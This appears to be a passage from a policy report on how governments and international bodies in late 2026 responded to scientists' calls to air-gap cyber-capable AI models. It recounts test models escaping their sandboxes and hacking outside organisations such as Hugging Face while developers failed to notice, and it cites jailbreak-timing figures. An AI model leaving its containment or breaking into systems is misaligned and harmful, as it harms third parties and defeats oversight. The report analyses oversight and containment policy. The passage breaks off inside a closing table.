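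The two governments planned for less openness than the scientists wanted. They agreed to share more information, with sensitive reports going through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Secrecy can be justified while a weakness remains open to attack, but the scientists wanted incident reports to become public eventually, and the announcement does not commit to this.

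Some of the letter's signatories advise the Canadian government. Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis are with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which is to work with its British counterpart under the renewed partnership, and Gillian Hadfield is on Carney's AI advisory council. Bengio has a financial tie to the government because his research receives public money.

The signatures of Papernot and Régis do not commit the Canadian government to anything, but they show that support for default air-gapping reaches into the institutions that Canada relies on for advice. This could make joint testing with Britain awkward. Under their partnership, the Canadian and British institutes are to explore "coordinated evaluation activities". The British institute deliberately tests some models with access to the open internet, whereas Papernot and Régis have asked testers to start from an air gap. If the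 institutes plan a joint hacking test, they will have to decide whether to connect the model to the internet.

### From October to early December

In the weeks after the letter, Solomon talked about rogue AI without discussing containment. At the Vancouver press conference, he distinguished between ordinary AI products, which he said Canada already regulates, and the most advanced models. He said a company needs approval to release an AI medical device, for example. He called the behaviour of advanced models "a real concern", because people expect a model to do one thing and "it goes rogue and does something else".

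This is close to one of the letter's two explanations for the break-ins, that people cannot reliably predict what models will do. Solomon did not address the other, careless security at the companies. He said that "to solve the alignment problem, you've got to build better AI," and cited Bengio's project, which aims to build an AI that by design cannot go rogue. Of the letter's requests, Canada had gone furthest towards meeting the one for more safety research, though it had committed the money before the letter appeared. It is uncertain how much of the $150 million is Canadian. The Canadian Press reported it in September as Canada's investment, but Jäger attributes it to Canada and Germany together.

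Solomon also said the government had put another $50 million into the Canadian AI Safety Institute. He described the institute's work as model testing, evaluation, release and incident reporting, the same four functions he gave the board. Canada may therefore see the board as an international counterpart of its institute. The domestic legislation he cited covers problems such as deepfakes, the deletion of personal data and "surveillance pricing", in which sellers use what they know about a customer to set the price. None of it would govern how a developer isolates a model during a test.

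Canada also signed the Paris Call, an international declaration on AI safety and security, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (10 November 2026).

The board remained a proposal. On 3 December, Solomon told reporters at INCYBER Forum Canada, a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa, that something had to be set up very quickly because AI safety and cybersecurity were urgent (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). Global News published the same article that afternoon as *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, next to a video about a cyberattack on a government website. Carney had confirmed that the attack compromised "some data", but the video's title does not attribute the attack to AI.

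By then eleven weeks had passed since Solomon's first meeting with other ministers. He and Carney had given the board a name, a model and four functions, and had promoted it to the G7 and other G20 countries. Searches found no founding document, budget or starting date, and no other government that had publicly agreed to join.

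## The United States, the European Union and Britain in October 2026

The US government, the European Union and Britain are not known to have replied to the letter in October. All three had made their positions clear in the two weeks before it appeared, and none demanded that developers keep cyber-capable models offline. The Trump administration relied on promises by AI companies, the EU considered its existing law sufficient, and Britain was preparing for an attack that its AI minister called inevitable.

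### The White House accord

President Trump and senior executives of six US technology companies signed the White House accord on 29 September, two weeks before the letter, though Reuters' report on the letter put the gap at a month. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Landymore wrongly names Sam Altman as the signatory for OpenAI. Four of the six companies had disclosed that their models broke into outside systems during tests.

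The two-page document asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, during training and after release. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal. An independent external auditor makes its own assessment. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all three and makes sure that the company acts.

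One clause deals directly with the summer's break-ins. The companies promise to work to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Each company can choose its own method, and either an air gap or a well-guarded internet connection would satisfy the clause. The word "unintended" clearly covers the break-ins, which no company wanted. It is less clear whether it covers the models' reaching the internet in the first place, because Irregular and the developers may never have agreed whether the models in its tests should be able to do so.

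The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to police themselves. He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and promised to name an official to oversee the agreement (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

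The text says that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law "over time". That looked unlikely to happen soon. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was deadlocked. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI.

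### Why promises may fall short

The scientists' demand for compulsory incident reports implies that voluntary promises are not enough. They gave no argument for this, but the accord's text provides most of one.

Under the accord, a company that loses control of a model has to tell its own directors and an auditor, which it will presumably choose and pay itself. It does not have to tell the victim, the government or other developers, even those that use the same outside tester. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. This overlaps with the main task of the letter's international body, except that the companies would be writing the standards for themselves.

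Internal controls also depend on managers listening to staff warnings. At OpenAI, one team saw some of the models' unauthorised internet access in late May, but the tests resumed in July. On the day of the accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face breach. According to Duball's summary of that report, executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. An outside auditor and a board committee might have caught these failures, which is the best argument for the accord. However, it gives the auditor no stated power to stop a test, and a company that ignored its auditor would break only a moral obligation.

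Trump sounded doubtful about outside inspection on the day he signed a document calling for independent audits. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters. He expected agencies such as the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch anyone who used the models for harm. That could work against a criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital, but it does little about a developer whose model breaks out of a badly built test.

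Academics disagreed about the accord. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". He expected the consequences of hacking incidents to grow as models improved, which is close to the prediction in the letter. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society wanted legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in safety.

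Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". It may have been less than that, since Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to. The accord was only two weeks old when the letter appeared, so nobody could yet judge it by its results.

Existing law might provide some enforcement. A class action in a California court accuses OpenAI of violating the state's computer fraud law in the Hugging Face breach. The plaintiffs argue that the models' autonomy is not a sufficient defence. If they win, developers will have a financial reason to contain their models whether or not the accord has an enforcement mechanism. A judgment could take years, though, and would not define adequate containment.

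The administration had two other arrangements that touch on the letter's subject. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes one of them, a voluntary framework agreed with leading AI companies in early August that lets the US government review frontier models. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews cover test environments or only the models.

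During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. The channel could carry some of the information that the letter's signatories want in an international record, but only between the two governments. Trump played down the agreement a week later, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." His speech at the UN in September had already made clear how Washington would probably respond to a proposal for an international body, before the scientists made theirs.

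### The dispute over Britain's early access

Britain's AI Security Institute examines new American models before their release if their developers agree. In late September the White House asked the developers to stop, as it wanted the models to go through a US review first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason: "Because they're American companies." The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), reports the request alongside Trump's view that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

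The reported objection was therefore about nationality and the order of testing, not the institute's containment failure in July, although that would have been an obvious reason for concern.

The companies did not resist the White House request, according to a Politico report cited by Kommersant, and Anthropic restricted the institute's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 25 September that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The request may not explain both refusals.

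On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had changed its mind and that developers could again give the institute early access without getting into trouble with the White House. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the number of articles about it suggests. Reuters attributed the news to the *Telegraph* on 12 October, then stated it as fact in its report on the letter the next day.

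Accounts also differ on what the administration did in September. Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing their models, whereas the Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), describes a request. The companies had no obvious legal duty to obey a request, but Anthropic complied. Pre-release testing in Britain therefore depends on the goodwill of both the developer and the US government, and either can withdraw it.

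Reuters interpreted the reversal as a softer American stance on international AI safety efforts. That may be right, but the decision permits cooperation without requiring it. The decision also came two days before the letter, so it cannot have been a response to it.

### Virkkunen's confidence in EU law

On 9 October, the Friday before the letter, Henna Virkkunen told Reuters that the AI Act could deal with the risks of rogue AI. Dunya News carried the Reuters report as *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). She argued that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle, so regulators can respond as the technology changes. Some technology companies had called the rules outdated, but she said lawmakers had anticipated new developments by requiring risk assessments, the involvement of outside experts and continued monitoring. A scientific panel of 60 experts would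 also advise the regulators.

She sounded more worried in an interview with European Newsroom, a group of news agencies. The Ukrainian site InternetUA summarised the interview on 10 October in *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для ШІ* (2026). She spoke of a "risk of very serious incidents" without proper safeguards. She mentioned agents that had left their test sandboxes and developers that had lost control of their own systems, and said that some models had become so powerful that they were getting harder to evaluate. She also called for international rules and expected countries that did not want to regulate AI to reconsider fairly soon.

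Virkkunen's two interviews are compatible, although the Reuters headline suggests that the EU was satisfied with its rules and the Ukrainian headline suggests that it wanted stricter ones. The Act can be adequate for companies that sell in Europe and still leave a gap where other countries have no comparable law. On that reading, Virkkunen was closer to the scientists than the Reuters report on the letter suggested, at least on the need for rules beyond Europe. She did not ask for models to be disconnected in either interview, but in August Anadolu Agency's *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (2026) had reported her saying that such technologies must operate within certain security constraints.

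### What the AI Act requires of the most capable models

The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The rules had already applied for a year, so they were in force during the summer's first break-ins, but the office could not yet punish violations.

Article 55 of the Act sets out the main duties for providers of the most capable models, which the law calls models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists "loss of control"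 and "cyber offence" among the risks that these providers must address.

The reporting duty is the part of the Act most similar to the letter, but it has a higher threshold. The Act defines a serious incident as one that causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The models that broke into Hugging Face obtained limited private data, and lawyers could argue about whether that qualifies. If a model left its sandbox but did no damage, the incident would not qualify, although it would belong in the record the scientists want. Reports under the Act also go to regulators, with no promise that the public will eventually see them.

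The cybersecurity duty is mainly meant to protect the model from theft, leaks and tampering. A developer could guard its model perfectly against intruders and still run a hacking test on a machine with an open internet connection.

The duty to reduce large-scale risks fits the break-ins better. A provider whose model is good at hacking has to reduce that risk, and isolating the model during tests would be a sensible way to do so. But Article 55 doesn't require an air gap or make isolation the default, so the choice is left to the provider.

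The Commission could come closer to requiring an air gap in an individual case. According to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026), its officials may seek technical records, examine how models work, question staff and order changes where a system doesn't comply with the law. These powers seem to allow an order to isolate a particular model. Such an order would follow an investigation, whereas the scientists want developers to isolate models from the start.

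Article 2 could weaken Virkkunen's claim. It says that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that this exempts the test of its research model, which was unreleased and was supposed to be in a simulated environment when it broke into Hugging Face. The Commission could answer that Article 55 mentions risks from a model's "development", and that a test stops being a simulation when the model attacks a real company. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, was already on sale by the time OpenAI identified it, which makes the Commission's case easier.

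In September, before Virkkunen spoke, Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts were already questioning how far the EU's powers extend when models escape from tests. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told her that current safeguards against AI threats were "entirely inadequate". He was speaking of safeguards in general, so his criticism applies to the companies at least as much as to the Act.

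The penalties for providers of general-purpose models are also smaller than some reports suggest. Article 101 of the Act caps their fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) describes the threat behind the law as massive fines or even bans, and Reuters mentions fines of up to 7% of turnover, but the 7% ceiling applies to prohibited practices such as social scoring. Even 3% is several billion euros for a company the size of Google.

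Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among its signatories. Meta, the fourth company with a break-in, has not signed. It must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way.

Virkkunen was right that the Act lets regulators act against a company that neglects these risks. But the text does not fully support the claim that the Act is sufficient, because the summer's failures happened during testing, where the Act's reach is least certain.

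### What Britain tests and what its ministers said

Citing information from the UK Parliament, the Chinese technology site IT Home reports in *英国将加强网络防御* (2026) that by April the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models with leading developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some of its findings led the developers to make changes before release.

The institute tests models' hacking ability and their safeguards. In December 2025 it reported that models completed about half of its apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from less than 9% in 2023. In 2025 a model also completed, for the first time, expert tasks that call for as much as ten years of experience. The time the institute's specialists needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, had risen from minutes to hours. These figures were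 almost a year old when the letter appeared, and models had improved since.

The institute has no legal power to demand a model, block its release or order a developer to isolate it. Its influence comes from its expertise and developers' willingness to cooperate, so a request from Washington was enough to interrupt its work.

Narayan, whose duties include the institute, had been saying that testing was not enough. *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 28 September that Narayan thought the risks had grown and that countries had to build up their defences. He was answering a question about the warning by Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher.

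He set out his plans in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, the day before the letter. The government published the speech as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). According to press previews, he would tell frontier AI companies to do more to secure their systems and say that Britain could not rely on them to regulate themselves. That position is closer to the scientists' than to the White House's. But the measures in the previews were mostly about protecting potential victims. The government planned to use advanced AI to defend its own departments, and the National Cyber Security Centre would give businesses more help.

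One measure overlaps with the letter. Butcher reports that Narayan planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before Parliament, so that companies running critical national infrastructure face stricter rules on reporting AI-related security breaches. Victims would have to report attacks, which they may notice before the AI developer does, as Hugging Face did. But the rule would probably not cover a company like Hugging Face, which does not run critical infrastructure.

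Britain's debate about security at AI companies was also partly about theft. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, told the *Guardian* that AI companies could not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. An air gap would also make theft harder, because a thief could not copy the model over a network. Neither Irving nor Narayan is reported to have made that argument.

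The National Cyber Security Centre issued the press release for the speech, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), with the Cabinet Office and the AI Security Institute. The centre is not known to have commented on air gaps for AI models.

### Same-day reports and the rest of October

Several British articles on AI and hacking were published on the same day as the letter, so they are easy to mistake for reactions to it. *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* (Collins, 2026) reported that Narayan wanted more done about unauthorised activity by AI agents. It went online about ten minutes before the letter's probable release. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) covered the government's plans for legal changes and incident response that morning. *AI minister Kanishka Narayan says major UK cyberattack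 is inevitable* (Ingham, 2026) appeared about twenty minutes after the letter and also reported a call by Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, for more testing of models. Bailey's call is compatible with the letter, provided that the testers contain the models.

The closest thing to a reaction from Brussels came on the morning of 14 October, when Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that the case raised doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. The inquiry originated before the letter, despite the suggestive timing. Commission officials had said on 31 July that they were in talks with both companies about the incidents, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent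 hacks*. Virkkunen told European Newsroom that OpenAI and Anthropic were also among the companies that had received the Commission's requests for information.

It is unclear how far the inquiry had advanced by mid-October. On 9 October Reuters wrote that the requests "could lead to investigations". Either the Commission took a further step within five days, or Euronews used "investigating" to describe the questions the Commission was already asking. If the Commission brought a case, it would have to decide whether Article 2 exempts a test that goes wrong. That decision would matter more for containment in Europe than a reply to the scientists, because a company could be fined for ignoring the decision.

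The three governments' silence is less certain than their earlier positions. Nobody searched specifically for statements made between 13 and 31 October by regulators or by cybersecurity agencies such as CISA in the United States and ENISA in the EU. A spokesperson may have replied to a reporter, or a minister may have answered a question in Parliament, without it appearing in the general coverage of the letter.

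## Government and international steps from November to early December 2026

In November, France, Britain and the UN Secretary-General each put forward plans for international cooperation on AI safety, while a company head and two members of Congress pressed for new laws in the United States. Most of these plans include common standards or some form of incident reporting. None is known to mention the letter or to propose keeping cyber-capable models off the internet, and some had begun before the scientists wrote it.

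### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers on 9 November, some at the Élysée Palace and others by video. They produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) signed it that day, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, and four civil society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's research organisation LawZero.

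The lists of signatories differ because the declaration stayed open for signature. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch government's copy, appeared the next morning with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone added. It omits, without explanation, the Japanese company Sakana AI, which was on the Canadian list.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, still took part in the discussion. Macron overstated the result when he wrote afterwards that everyone had made commitments. Of the four developers whose models had broken into outside systems during tests, only OpenAI and Anthropic made any.

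The signatories mention the earlier efforts they are building on, including a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September and the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which Canada's prime minister had signed. They don't mention the scientists' letter, although it was less than four weeks old and Bengio had signed it.

They also do not mention air gaps, sandboxes or internet access. The developers come closest by committing to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". These mechanisms can include restrictions and pauses, so a company could choose to cut a model's connection.

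A shutdown only helps once somebody decides to use it. OpenAI could have switched off its models at any time between their first unauthorised internet access and the Hugging Face breach, but the people in charge didn't understand what was happening. An air gap would have protected Hugging Face even while nobody was watching. However, the shutdown promise can cover a product that has to be online to be useful, which an air gap can't.

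The declaration is closer to the letter on standards. The signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, backed by shared technical standards and with special attention to hacking and loss of control. But they do not create an international body to write the standards. Developers are to follow safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, and an existing network of government testing institutes would help make results comparable. Two countries could therefore recognise different rules for connecting a model to the internet.

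The signatories also agree to set up a public repository, which could include test results and protocols for red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The repository would be a natural place for instructions on how to isolate a hacking test, though nobody has promised to put them there.

The part on incident reporting is broad but weakly worded. It covers "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and "precursor signals" of serious harm. A model that leaves its sandbox and does no damage could be such a signal, so more events would qualify than under the EU's AI Act. However, the signatories only "recognize the value" of improving existing arrangements for sharing this information, while the scientists wanted reporting to be compulsory. The signatories also leave open whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. They promise to publish the non-sensitive findings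 of their evaluations, but make no such promise about incident reports.

If OpenAI had followed the Paris Call in May, it might have told the US government or other developers about the first unauthorised access, but it could also have said nothing without breaking a promise.

Two passages differ on outside scrutiny. The first commits all the signatories to strict compliance with safety standards, with oversight by national authorities and independent evaluation. A company that wanted to keep an evaluator out would rely on the second, in which developers agree to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements.

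The copies also differ on verification. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list it among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version does not. Verification would matter for isolation in particular, because no outsider was responsible for checking OpenAI's test environment before the Hugging Face breach.

The declaration covers some matters that the scientists left out. Developers acknowledge the danger of users removing safeguards from downloadable models, and policymakers commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers. Such channels might have helped at OpenAI, where staff reportedly raised security concerns months before the breach. Policymakers also recognise that the law should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.

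CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call is too weak. The complaint is fair, because the text has no penalties and no shared limits on risk. The call still goes further than the White House accord in one area, by making it a common task to warn others about incidents.

### The EU leaders in Dublin

Four days later, European Union leaders met in Dublin for their first in-depth discussion of AI. The French presidency's website listed the meeting as an informal European Council devoted to the subject. According to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026), Commission president Ursula von der Leyen described plans for seven AI "gigafactories" (large computing centres) costing about €30 billion. She said Europe's wider goal of technological sovereignty would cost €500 billion or more.

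Her figures concern Europe's capacity to build and run AI. The leaders are not known to have made any decision at the meeting on isolating models, an international body or incident reports, or on whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during a test. They may have discussed such things in private.

Of the EU's 27 members, only Finland, France and the Netherlands were on the published lists of Paris Call signatories. Germany was not, although it had joined the statement by Canada and 19 other countries at the UN in September.

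### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, went further than the Paris signatories on oversight. On 23 November he spoke at an AI safety summit that the UN and the government of Barbados co-hosted in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted UN members to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with credible, independent oversight.

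The timetable was vaguer than the headlines suggested. In the UN's own news report, which allAfrica carried as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the UN chief called on governments to begin discussions. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported this as a call to establish the safeguards themselves. Negotiating a text takes less time than putting working inspectors in place, and even agreeing on a text within twelve months would be quick for the UN.

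According to *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune, the UN chief suggested that the framework start with agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. He expanded on this at the Security Council the next day, calling for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also wanted AI companies to be held accountable, as companies in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy are.

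A common baseline could include a default air gap for hacking tests, but Guterres is not reported to have proposed one. According to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), he cited cyberattacks and recent technology outages as evidence of what digital technology can do without adequate controls. His point was more general than that of the scientists, who were writing about models that got out of their test environments.

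Guterres's remarks on incidents are much closer to the scientists' position. He wanted more transparency about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another, whereas the scientists wanted a reporting obligation. In aviation, a near miss can reveal the same faulty procedure as a collision, and the crews survive to explain it. The AI equivalent might be a model that leaves its sandbox but stops before it enters anyone's system. Guterres's wording would clearly cover this, but the letter's reporting duty might not.

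Countries without AI developers have a particular interest in such a record. A model being tested in California could accidentally target a ministry in Barbados. The Barbadian government could not order the developer to hand over logs, and might never learn whose model was responsible. Even Canada, which has far larger security agencies, heard about the attempted intrusion at its national archives from a private American lab.

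But the summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, is mainly about money and skills. It urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI processors. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said they had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, without tying this to isolation or a registry.

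Secretary-General António Guterres can propose a framework, but member states have to agree on it. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the 2026 General Assembly, compared with three in 2017. The 135 presumably included Donald Trump, who had rejected international control of the technology. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so almost all of the time before the deadline will fall in the term of his successor, who will have to win US support.

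### Burnham's Manchester Compact

On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that nations had to accept the core principle that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain holds the group's presidency.

On 22 September, before the letter, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Burnham's plan to use the presidency to broker a global agreement. The government's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), mentions neither the scientists nor air gaps.

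Burnham's main worry was also different. He warned of a tipping point at which AI systems could build and improve themselves with little or no human direction, whereas the letter is about existing models that can hack. A self-improving system would be dangerous for other reasons too, but if it were good at hacking, keeping it inside its intended environment would matter even more.

The compact would have four "guardrails". AI should do what people want, and people should be able to "tell when it is going wrong and step in". Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public know about them. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have good reason to trust that AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

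The first of these combines alignment with monitoring but leaves out containment, which should hold a model back when alignment has failed and nobody has noticed yet. During the months when Anthropic had not noticed its models' break-ins, a person with full authority to step in would not have known to do so.

Burnham's outline is the closest of these steps to the letter on incident reporting, because it includes the public. The scientists would let the public see reports "eventually", while Burnham wants developers to report quickly. Neither gives a number of days, and it is not yet clear whether the compact would make reporting a legal duty.

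The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Burnham promised to pass, would require the organisations it covers to report serious attacks within 24 hours or risk tougher fines. It applies to essential services such as health, energy and water, and would extend to data centres and companies that manage IT for others. The bill as the government describes it doesn't require a developer to report that its own model has escaped.

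Burnham had in mind an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. He said its speed and nature suggested that the hackers had used AI tools, though the investigation was still going on. If he is right, people misused a model, and an air gap around test machines does little to prevent that.

He also asked the AI Security Institute to publish its briefing to him. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute's finding that current safety methods have "significant limitations". The institute saw no reliable proof that these methods would work for more powerful systems. These findings support the scientists' case for a barrier that doesn't depend on a model's behaviour, though the government did not draw that conclusion in its announcement.

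The institute may soon have to take a position, because it is due to publish, before the next G20 meeting in Miami, details of new international standards for discussion. The standards could cover when a hacking test may connect to the internet and who has to approve it, which would affect the institute's own tests with open internet access.

Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, portrays a prime minister who wants Britain "in the driving seat". The G20 gives him a better set of participants than Macron has, since both the United States and China are members. But he needs both to agree, and a text they would both sign may contain little more than the principle of human control.

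### Proposals for American law

In the United States, proposals for binding rules came from outside the administration. In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation for frontier AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He opposes a general pause but wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

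This goes well beyond the voluntary White House accord, which Amodei had signed, and would give the authorities more power than the scientists asked for. However, these main measures do not include isolation, so a company could keep a new model away from AI research for the full 90 days while giving it hacking tests on a machine with an internet connection.

Outside evaluators working inside the company might have made more difference. At OpenAI, an evaluator with the right to publish or to call a regulator could have asked why the tests resumed after the first unauthorised internet access, provided they saw the same logs as the staff.

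David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, often by burdening smaller competitors. The charge has some merit, because a large company can absorb the cost of risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up can. But it fits the waiting period poorly, because that would apply to whichever company had just built a much stronger model, which could well be Anthropic. It would also be harder to make against the letter, since most of the signatories work at universities or public research institutes.

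Sacks's answer also did not resolve the safety question. A rule can favour a large company and still prevent break-ins, and an administration that dislikes the rule's author could write a better rule.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted much stronger measures. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act dates from September, before the letter, and has not become law. It would outlaw both AI far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) criticizes those traits as too broad. If the magazine is right, the ban could cover the cyber-capable models already on sale, leaving little need to decide how to contain them.

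In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), was a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would not have addressed the summer's incidents, which occurred while models were taking hacking tests. In early December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and repeated the call for a pause and a ban (Newsweek, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, 2026).

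The scientists' request for an air gap was also more modest than a ban. To ban a kind of model, Congress would have to define it and then stop companies from building it, whereas isolating a model during tests would only require regulating how a company connects its machines, and the company could continue its research. No member of Congress is known to have taken up the request.

### China, Japan, India and the G7

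China's view of an international body for containment is unknown. It stayed out of the Paris Call, with no reported explanation. Its state news agency, Xinhua, covered Guterres's speech in Barbados, but this shows only that the agency considered the speech newsworthy. Xinhua's Chinese-language report emphasizes his warning that AI could deepen inequality between countries. It mentions independent oversight and lessons from serious incidents, but omits the one-year deadline included in the agency's English report.

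A registry without China would have a significant gap, since the OECD's public monitor had named the Chinese company Moonshot in its entry on the summer's escapes. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing would not fill that gap for other governments.

Japan was on the Dutch list of Paris Call signatories, so it supports common standards and sharing incident reports in the weak form set out in the declaration. India was on neither list and is not known to have taken a position on a containment body. Burnham will need India's consent too, because it belongs to the G20.

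Four G7 members, Britain, Canada, France and Japan, signed the Paris Call, while Germany, Italy and the United States did not appear on either list. The declaration refers to earlier G7 work on AI, including a meeting in Evian, but the G7 is not known to have endorsed an international body to carry out the tasks in the letter. No member other than Canada had publicly committed to Canada's technology stability board.

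### The letter's demands and the later steps

The table includes independent oversight because Reuters attributed that demand to the scientists, although the letter does not contain it. "None known" means no such measure appears in the published text or in reports of the step.

| Step | Isolation of cyber-capable models | International standards | Incident reporting | Independent oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
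| Paris Call, 9 November | None; developers promise shutdown mechanisms | Common technical standards, but no new body | Sharing encouraged; no clear duty, no promise to publish | Outside evaluation, with developers' support "where appropriate" |
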